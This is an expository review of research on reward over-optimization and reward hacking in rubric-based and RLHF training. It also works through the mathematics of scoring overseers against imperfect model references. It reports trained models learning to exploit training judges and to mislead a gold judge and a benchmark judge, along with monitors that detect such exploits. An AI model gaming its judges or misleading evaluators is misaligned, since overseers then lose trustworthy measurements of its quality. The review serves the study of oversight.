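Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that "nearly all prior works" on overoptimization rely on synthetic settings. Their main experiments did too, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller proxies, but they also ran a check without the gold model.

They started from the explanation that proxies fail on unfamiliar answers. They called an answer unsupported if it contained any token (a word or piece of a word) that the proxy's training data made very unlikely at that point. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Two repeat runs showed smaller gaps of about 9 and 16 points. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on, so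 the proxy was least reliable late in training, when the chatbot depended on it most.

Dai and colleagues train the proxy both to score answers and to predict the next token in its own training data. During reinforcement learning, any token with a predicted probability below a small threshold gets the lowest possible value, and the chatbot learns to avoid it. With this method, the gold model's score kept rising, while most rival methods overoptimized. The rivals included ensembles of four proxies, and Dai and colleagues argue that ensembles still fail when every member overrates the same unfamiliar answer.

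For the more realistic check, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, without relabeling it with a gold model. They then used GPT-4o to compare answers from different stages of training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won against the chatbot before reinforcement learning.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
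|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The new method again performed better, so its advantage does not depend on one particular gold model. The evidence of overoptimization is weaker. Dai and colleagues describe the drop in the top row as severe, but the later version still won 47% of its direct comparisons with the earlier one, and two points in time give little evidence of a trend.

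They also call these results human evaluation, although GPT-4o gave the verdicts. The check is less independent than it sounds, because UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company, and both models may favor responses that people would not. In this respect, the check is further from human judgment than the 2022 experiment, whose gold model was trained on human ratings.

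### When the gold model is wrong

An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows how a gold model's own mistakes affect the results. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers one proxy picked as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates (n) | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
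| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer has a high proxy score and a low gold score, which is how the experiment defines overoptimization. The pothole answer is also wrong, but it has a higher gold score than the correct answer, sponge, so the experiment counts it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues note that scores for single questions are much noisier than their averages, and one riddle can't show how often the gold model scores a wrong answer above the correct one. But averaging over more questions wouldn't remove the problem if the gold model tends to make the same kind of mistake.

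The findings about how a proxy fails hold despite this. A small model that learns from a limited number of comparisons will go wrong when another model optimizes against it, and larger proxies and cautious ensembles delay or reduce the damage. Those results concern the distance between a learner and a fixed target, and a gold model that scores answers oddly is still a fixed target. However, the number of candidates at which answers are actually best depends on how closely the gold score follows the judgment of people who know the subject.

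A gold judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may still misjudge answers from a model trained to score highly on a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the gold judge matched preferences inferred from Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs. However, people wrote those stories, and the judge was used to score what a model wrote after training against a proxy.

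## What happens when frontier models check a weaker training judge?

One way to guard against a gold judge's mistakes is to use several strong judges from different developers and keep them out of training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The overseer was a cheaper judge that supplied the training signal. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which checked the overseer's verdicts afterwards.

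### Rewards from a checklist

The experiment used medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". The training judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points but misses one worth 3 gets a reward of 0.7. (Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. The rubrics in these training runs had only positive weights.)

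The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. Its medical questions average more than 30 criteria each.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both medicine and science. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with otherwise identical settings. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers had chosen the two judges by comparing candidates with the panel's majority vote. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical and 75.8% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on about 92% in both fields.

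### The exploitation rate

When the training judge's scores rise faster than the panel's, part of the rise comes from real improvement and part from the judge's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the model had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

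$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\, N J}{\sum w\, N}$$

$N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and $J$ is 1 when the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3 and one of those worth 1. The rate is 4/10, or 40%. If a single panel member accepts the criterion worth 3, the rate falls to 10%.

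| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of what the judge was newly rewarding. When the researchers repeated this run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

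A model can improve even when its exploitation rate is high. In the same medical run, the panel's score for the 7-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Because the exploitation rate is a share of new credits, it can rise because exploits become more common or because real gains become rarer. The panel's roughly flat score after step 250 suggests that real gains had largely stopped.

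GPT-5.4 also described what went wrong in each of the 53,447 rejected credits from the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted something only loosely related. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Many of the errors depend on how strictly the criterion is read, so an expert might well agree with the training judge on some. GPT-5.4 had also taken part in the disagreements it was explaining.

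### How reliable is the panel?

Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it, so one lenient member can clear it. This rule protects against a single harsh judge, but if all three wrongly reject the same criterion, the rate comes out too high. To check how often the panel is right, they compared its verdicts with about 6,400 pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts. The table gives each grader's macro-F1 against those labels.

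| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members score between 79.4 and 81.3, which the researchers say is within the range of agreement between human graders. But the strong training judge does just as well. When two graders are about equally accurate, neither can be assumed to be right in most of their disagreements, so the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong medical run may include many that experts would have allowed. The result for the weak judge is more reliable because GPT-4o-mini agrees with experts less than any panel member does.

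The check also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which the experts had graded against other rubrics, so it can't show how well the panel grades answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

The medical test HealthBench comes closer. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and the researchers tested both medical models on 1,000 of its questions throughout training. The original model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores, the model lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports 25%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

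So the difference between the two training judges does not depend on automatically written rubrics. It could still depend on a model's verdicts, because GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met the physicians' criteria. The decline under the weak judge is also only 1.5 points, in a single run.

Another check needs no judge. At regular intervals, the researchers collected the model's answers with the rubric in its prompt. They then compared the probabilities that the same model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The average difference in log probability per token is the self-internalization gap. It shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judges' scores kept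 rising almost to the end. The turning point the panel found was therefore probably a real change in the model rather than a quirk of the panel.

In medicine, the original model scored about 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric, twice the highest score that training achieved without the rubric. It could already meet most of the criteria when it was told what they were.

### The same panel without the rubric

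The exploitation rate measures whether the training judge applied the rubric correctly, assuming the rubric itself is sound. To test the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers to 500 questions from the original model and from the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

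Ties don't explain the reversal. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel chose the trained model in the comparison with the rubric and the original model in the one without it. The 1-to-7 ratings from the comparison without the rubric show where the trained model lost.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
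| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things rather than avoiding faults. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers met more of the inclusion criteria, met slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults, and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers stress that these are correlations, since they did not train a model on rubrics with more penalties.

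The panel's verdict without the rubric isn't its unbiased opinion, because that comparison also came with detailed instructions. The judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This is sensible for judging medical answers, but it counts against the kind of answer that training had produced. No doctor or patient compared the same answers, so nobody knows which of the two verdicts people would agree with.

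The same three models gave opposite verdicts under two reasonable sets of instructions, so a model reference includes its instructions, and naming the models alone doesn't fully describe it. Using models from three developers did not prevent this. Without a rubric, each panel member on its own preferred the original model on 68–73% of questions, so the opposite verdicts came from the change in instructions rather than from differences among the panel members.

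The physicians' rubrics produced a smaller conflict. On HealthBench, the verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of questions, compared with 27.8% for the automatically written rubrics. Training lowered the overall rating by only 0.24. Criteria for avoiding faults carry 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics, which fits the explanation, but the questions also differed.

### One gold judge for labels and scores

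In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, used the older design from Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiment, in which one gold judge both labels the data for smaller judges and scores the chatbots those judges train. The gold judge, which is the expert in this design, was gpt-oss-120b, a model used as an overseer in the Scale AI experiment.

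The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used these scores to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then rewarded them for matching its scores. They used each judge to train three small chatbots for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the chatbots on 1,000 new prompts.

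Before using the judges in training, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers. Agreement is a common basis for choosing a judge, but it did not predict which judges would be useful.

| Training judge | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Gold scores of the chatbots it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 0.878 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | rose, then fell |
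| 8B, reasoning, practice only | 0.860 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation and practice | 0.859 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation and practice | 0.893 | rose to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table still led to ordinary overoptimization, while a 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement produced chatbots that the gold judge rated very highly. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is a weak predictor of agreement on the answers a chatbot finds later, as it is trained to raise its score.

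The chatbots trained with the reasoning judges learned to mislead the gold judge instead of giving better answers. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which made it look as if the reasoning judges had solved the problem. The researchers discovered the strategy when they read the outputs, and it appeared throughout the 100 they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter it, without success.

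The outputs also misled another judge. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The best-known of these chatbots, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the harder general prompts, but a chatbot trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers reached 86.2% on those prompts by similar means.

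This does not happen with every model or judge. The other two chatbots in the main experiment did less well on Arena-Hard. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that exploits learned against two of its judges partly fooled a Llama model, but those learned against a third hardly fooled it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge is effective only if it has access to the gold judge's reasoning. The same results could also arise because a small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning learns to overlook the same things, so a chatbot that fools the small judge also fools the gold judge. Judges that only practised, without imitating the gold judge, did not lead chatbots to such a strategy.

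### How the two designs limit circularity

The experiments took different precautions against a reference that shares the errors of what it scores.

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Three models from three developers | One model |
| Reference's part in training | None | Labels the judges' data, supplies reasoning to imitate |
| Human check | Expert labels on other models' answers | Researchers read 100 outputs |
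| Further check by a model | GPT-4.1 with physicians' rubrics | GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard-V2 |
| Length of training | Up to 475 steps | Up to 1,200 steps |

Keeping the reference out of training is the more important precaution, but the reference can still share the training judge's mistakes. In the Scale AI experiment, OpenAI made both training judges and one of the three panel members, GPT-5.4. Credit counts as exploited only if all three panel members reject it, so if GPT-5.4 makes the same lenient mistake as the training judge, the measured exploitation rate will be too low. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not rule out shared evaluator failure modes" and that they had the resources for only one training run per configuration.

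Liu and colleagues chose a gold judge from outside the Qwen3 family because their training judges were Qwen3 models. But choosing another family helps little once the training judges have learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Based on their results, Liu and colleagues warn of a related problem, "over-reliance on a single LLM as a judge or a single benchmark".

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a biased reference can still be useful. In this later experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the judge used to train a model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the model. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the score Claude gave the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. A reference that is always too harsh or too lenient by the same amount shifts its whole curve up or down, which can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose.

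Yang and colleagues concede that a reference whose errors change as the model changes could do so. The gold judge at Meta had errors of this kind, but they grew in the chatbot's favor, so its scores rose along with the training judge's. Scores that drift apart are therefore fairly good evidence that something is wrong, but scores that rise together are much weaker evidence that the answers are improving.

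For the same reason, the steady exploitation rate under gpt-oss-120b offers limited reassurance about using that model as a training judge. The runs at Scale AI were shorter and included a small KL divergence penalty, while the misleading strategy at Meta emerged after 700 steps or more without such a penalty. Steps in the two experiments are not equivalent, but a longer run at Scale AI might have exposed the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, lists protecting the reference itself from exploitation as an open problem.

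### A judge with a planted fault

Both experiments had to infer the training judge's faults from other models' verdicts or from reading the outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding the fault themselves. Their testbed, CHERRL, computes the training reward as

$$\text{biased score} = \text{clean score} + \alpha\, b$$

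The clean score comes from an ordinary judge with a rubric. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and to 0 if not. The size of the bonus is set by $\alpha$, usually 0.5. The features were particular words, phrases of good wishes, self-praise and a fixed layout. Qwen3.5-27B was used for both judges, and Qwen3-4B was the model being trained.

Subtracting the clean score from the biased one leaves only the bonus. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an average gap of 0.1 means the second judge detected the feature in a fifth of the answers, however good the clean judge is. The researchers could therefore see the exploit spreading without a trustworthy reference. They dated its onset to the first step at which both the gap and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

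The model exploited the fault in six of eight settings. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
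| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical answers | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical answers | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical answers | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Six runs of one small model can't establish a general rule. But a panel of frontier models could not have produced even this limited finding, because nobody would have known which feature to count or when the exploit began.

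Knowing when an exploit began also lets researchers score methods for detecting it. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searched the training logs without access to the clean scores or the planted feature. Its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor that checked sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six exploits.

The testbed can also expose a weak benchmark. The model that had learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test with verifiable instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted fault. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the other model. The two-point difference may be noise, but the Arena-Hard scores did not show the damage that was obvious on IFBench. The researchers suspect that the learned habits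 happened to suit the grading model.

The clean judge's score may still be wrong, even though the fault is known. Wang and colleagues call the score an "operational reference" for quality, and their claims that answers got worse depend on it. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement is close, but the sample is small and the graders were checking their own experiment.

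The planted features are also simpler than most natural faults. A program can search for particular words, but it can't easily find answers that meet only half of a medical criterion. The faults were also only in the training judge, not in the reference. Planting one in the reference would test whether an experiment's other checks can catch the kind of failure that the Meta and Yale researchers found only by reading the outputs.

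## What does a score against a model's answers measure?

When a model supplies the reference, an overseer's score is the share of items on which the two agree, which researchers usually report as accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines treat a model judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as varying the prompt. The score equals the overseer's true accuracy if the reference is always right. Otherwise, the score can be too high or too low, depending on how many of the reference's mistakes the overseer repeats.

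### The formula for two possible verdicts

Suppose every item has one right verdict and one wrong one, as when an overseer calls an answer sound or flawed. Let $a$ be the share of items the overseer gets wrong, $r$ the share the reference gets wrong, and $q$ the share both get wrong. At least one of them is wrong on $a + r - q$ of the items, so both are right on $1 - a - r + q$. They also agree on the $q$ items where both are wrong, because there is only one wrong verdict to give. The measured score is therefore

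$$\text{score} = 1 - a - r + 2q$$

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived the same formula while looking for a way to estimate classifiers' accuracy without correct labels.

The overseer's true accuracy is $1 - a$, so the score is off by $2q - r$. Let $c$ be the overseer's error rate on only those items that the reference gets wrong. Then $q = cr$, and

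$$\text{score} - \text{true accuracy} = r(2c - 1)$$

The score is too high exactly when the overseer repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes ($c > 1/2$). It is never off by more than $r$.

In this example, the reference is wrong on 10 of 100 items. The first four overseers below are equally accurate and differ only in how many of those 10 mistakes they repeat.

| Overseer | Reference's mistakes repeated | True accuracy | Score |
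|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats none | 0 of 10 | 80% | 70% |
| Errs independently | 2 of 10 | 80% | 74% |
| Repeats half | 5 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Repeats all | 10 of 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Is always right | 0 of 10 | 100% | 90% |

The last two overseers get the same score. One makes 20 mistakes and gets credit for half of them, while the other makes none and loses 10 points for being right where the reference is wrong.

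The reference's error rate limits the size of the bias but doesn't determine it. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a four-item example in which a classifier and its reference are each wrong on two items and share one of those errors. The score is 50%, which equals the classifier's true accuracy, even though the reference is no more accurate than random guessing.

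A measure that covers only one kind of item can err in the opposite direction from the overall score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a fifth of patients are ill and the reference test finds half of them with no false alarms, so it is wrong on 10% of patients. The new test detects 80% of the ill patients. Its detection rate measured against the reference test is also 80% if the two tests err independently, and 96% if their errors among ill patients have a correlation of 0.4. In the second case, however, overall agreement works out at 85%, which is below the new test's true accuracy of 88%. An oversight experiment could likewise overstate the share of flawed answers an overseer catches while understating the overseer's overall accuracy on the same verdicts.

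Correcting for chance agreement does not solve the problem. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) studied the Matthews correlation coefficient, which its supporters recommend because a classifier should have to do well on both classes to score highly. Foody found that a classifier no better than a coin toss could still score fairly high when the reference was imperfect.

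### Error correlation and longer lists of answers

The overlap $q$ also follows from the two error rates and the correlation $\rho$ between the errors:

$$q = ar + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,r(1-r)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this equation for the rate at which two models both accept a false claim. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

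For the overseer with 80% accuracy, the score is $0.74 + 0.24\rho$. This matches its true accuracy when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.25 and overstates it when the correlation is higher. That threshold is fairly easy to reach, since Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' text verdicts on false claims. The correlation in the example can't exceed about 0.67, because at that point the overseer repeats all 10 of the reference's mistakes.

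Very good overseers can't benefit this way. The overlap can't be larger than the overseer's error rate, so an overseer that makes less than half as many errors as the reference always scores below its true accuracy. In the example, an overseer that is right 97% of the time would score between 87% and 93%.

When there are more than two possible answers, two parties can both be wrong and still disagree. If $s$ is the share of items on which they give the same wrong answer, the score becomes

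$$\text{score} = 1 - a - r + q + s$$

and it is too high when $q + s$ exceeds $r$. On a four-option test, two parties that choose evenly among the wrong options will pick the same one in a third of their joint errors. The independent overseer's score then falls from 74% to about 73%, but an overseer that copies the reference's wrong answers still gets 90%. A longer list of answers makes accidental matches rarer without making copying less profitable. Many oversight experiments also ask for a simple accept-or-reject verdict on a long answer, so the two-answer formula applies to them however open-ended the original task was.

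### What happens to a recovered gap

Performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on three scores, and a flawed reference can distort all of them. Suppose an overseer is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with help, and the model playing the expert is right 90% of the time. The help has closed 10 points of the true 20-point gap, or half.

The model expert scores 100% against its own answers. If the unaided overseer's errors are independent of the expert's, it scores 66%, so the measured gap is 34 points. If the helped overseer's errors are also independent, it scores 74%, for a PGR of 24%. If it repeats all the expert's mistakes, it scores 90%, for a PGR of 71%. The measured PGR is correct only if the helped overseer repeats about 65% of the expert's mistakes.

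The assistant's help can produce a good result without making the overseer more accurate. If the assistant corrects seven of the overseer's mistakes in every 100 items but persuades it to make seven new ones that the expert also makes, true accuracy stays at 70%, while the score against the expert's answers rises from 66% to 80%. The researchers would report that their method had recovered 41% of the gap.

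### When a ranking survives

Researchers who only want to know which of two methods is better can tolerate some bias, as long as it affects both methods about equally. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the true accuracies of two overseers, with the first one better, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their error rates on the items the reference gets wrong. Subtracting one score from the other shows that the better overseer stays ahead if

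$$A_1 - A_2 > 2r\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

If the two overseers repeat the reference's mistakes equally often, the right-hand side is zero and the measured difference equals the true difference. If both err independently of the reference, and the reference is right more than half the time, the better overseer still scores higher, but every difference is multiplied by $1 - 2r$. If the reference has a 10% error rate, a true difference of two points is measured as 1.6.

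The ranking of two overseers can reverse when the less accurate one resembles the reference more. An overseer with 82% accuracy and independent errors scores 75.6%. One with 80% accuracy that repeats 70% of the reference's mistakes scores 84%, more than eight points higher. Only a true lead of more than 20 points would guarantee the correct ranking regardless of overlap, and competing oversight methods rarely differ by that much.

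### How errors come to be shared

The most obvious cause is that the reference is the same model as the assistant, or a closely related one. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) list this among 14 ways that evaluation by language models goes wrong in information retrieval, the study of search systems, in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. One precaution is to reserve a model or model family for evaluation only, but they warn that some bias may remain because different models learn from overlapping text. They consider a majority vote of several judges more robust, leaving out any judge that shares a lineage with the system under test.

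Training on the reference's labels has a similar effect, since the overseer also learns the reference's mistakes. This applies to the small judges that Liu and colleagues trained on a gold judge's scores and reasoning. The resulting scores can be misleading, as an example from dentistry shows. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews software that learns to find infected tooth roots from dentists' readings of X-rays. A single digital X-ray view revealed only 27% of the infections found in tissue samples. Software that agreed with 90% of the dentists' positive readings and otherwise behaved as the dentists do would find about 26% of infections, but a study scored against those readings would report that it found 90%.

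A reference model's errors can also affect the score through the questions or rubric it writes. If the model leaves an important criterion out of the rubric, an overseer that misses the same point loses no marks. Dietz and colleagues add that a human-written rubric offers little protection if a language model can guess its contents, because a system can then tailor its answers to the rubric without having seen it.

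Human labels can contain a model's errors too. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before giving their own judgment became much more likely to agree with it, even when it was plainly wrong. An answer key that experts "verified" after seeing the model's answers may therefore be closer to those answers than to what the experts would have said on their own. Dietz and colleagues suggest including deliberately wrong labels to see whether the checkers notice.

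Two judges with no common training can also make the same mistakes if both lack the same evidence. When an infection doesn't appear on an X-ray, the dentist and the software both miss it, even if the dentist never sees the software's verdict. Alkhattab and Bokhary found that 33 of 44 studies used a reading of the same image as their reference. One family of commercial software detected 92.3% of infections when the reference was a reading of the same X-rays and 47.9% when the reference was a separate three-dimensional scan. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole difference. Similarly, if an overseer and the model that supplies the reference answers both read a program without running it, both can miss faults that appear only when it runs.

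Leniency is another simple cause. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models decide whether passages answered a search query. Compared with human labels, the models were too generous on 19–45% of passages and too strict on 2–11%. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers are flawed, and a lenient reference accepts 10 of the flawed ones but makes no other mistakes. An overseer that accepts everything is right on 70 answers but scores 80% against the reference, because it makes the same 10 mistakes without having copied them.

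Agreement figures alone don't show any of this. Platanios and colleagues showed that three judges' error rates can be calculated exactly from how often each pair agrees, but only if the judges err independently and do better than chance. Without independence, three judges give four equations with seven unknowns, too few to determine the error rates. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of items and any two are wrong together on 10%. Each pair then agrees 80% of the time, and a researcher who assumed independence would put the error rate at about 11%. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves a related limit for rankings of candidates that averaging or adding judges cannot remove. In simulations, all the standard corrections for an imperfect reference tested in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the errors depended on each other.

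### Why the score rewards deference

An overseer that can consult the reference model gets the best possible score by always agreeing with it. If the model has the same 10% error rate, that overseer would score 100% and be right 90% of the time. Another overseer might catch half of the model's mistakes, which is what researchers hope to see in an oversight experiment. It would be right 95% of the time, but its score would drop to 95% because each correction would be marked wrong.

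Using a different model as the reference weakens this incentive but may not reverse it. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 15 items out of 100 and the reference is wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of them. An overseer that always defers to the assistant is right on 85 items and scores 93% against the reference. A more careful overseer corrects five of the assistant's mistakes, three of which the reference shares. It is right on 90 items but scores 92%, because it loses three points on the shared mistakes and gains two on the others.

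Bowman and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell that their participants sometimes trusted the assistant too much. If they had scored the participants against the assistant's own answers, this misplaced trust would have counted as success. The problem is worst when researchers compare methods that encourage different amounts of trust. A debate that prompts the overseer to question the strong model could score lower than a friendly conversation that persuades the overseer to agree, even if the debate leads to more correct verdicts.

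### Soboroff's ceiling

Ian Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC, a yearly comparison of search systems. For each query, a person reads the documents that the competing systems ranked highest and decides which are relevant. This typically takes six contractors two to four weeks, and many researchers would like a language model to do it instead. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues against this because the model then becomes "a ceiling on performance".

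He argues that no search system can score above the key, because a system gets a perfect score by listing all the documents that the key marks as relevant before any others. A better system might find a relevant document that the key leaves out, but the test would count that document as a mistake, so a system that improves on the key must score below 100%. This is why the overseer that is always right scores 90% in the earlier example.

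Soboroff accepts that the same holds for human keys, since every such test measures a system against the key, "not with respect to the universe". He considers this tolerable for search, where the aim is to reproduce what people find relevant. If a model writes the key, the target becomes the model's own ability instead. He also asks why anyone who trusted a model to write the key wouldn't use that model as the search system.

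The ceiling is an even bigger problem for oversight research, which is meant to prepare for systems that surpass every available judge. If the supervised model finds a real flaw that the reference misses, an overseer that accepts the correction loses a point.

Soboroff's proof does not fully support his conclusion that a new and better model will score worse than the old one because it must disagree with the key. The conclusion holds if the old model wrote the key or shares most of its errors. But if the key is wrong on 10% of items, a new model with 95% accuracy scores at least 85%, while an older model with 80% accuracy, whose errors are independent of the key's, scores 74%. The test can still detect progress among systems that are clearly worse than the reference model, but for systems near its level, the score mostly measures how much they resemble it.

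Soboroff also allows an exception. A model can write a useful key if it has information that the systems under test lack, for instance because it was trained on human judgments of the same queries. A judge that knows the intended answer, or has a list of what the user wanted, has a similar advantage and can mark a more capable model's work as long as that information is right and the judge applies it properly.

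### Do rankings hold in practice?

Researchers in information retrieval have replied that they mainly need to know which system is better, and that they can often learn this from a flawed key. Evidence from human keys supports this. Soboroff recounts that his colleague Ellen Voorhees found in 1998 that people disagree about which documents are relevant, but that swapping one person's judgments for another's hardly changes the ranking of the systems. *Judging the Judges* (2024) similarly concludes that cheaper methods of judging language models may be good enough for deciding which of two models is better, even if the scores are unreliable.

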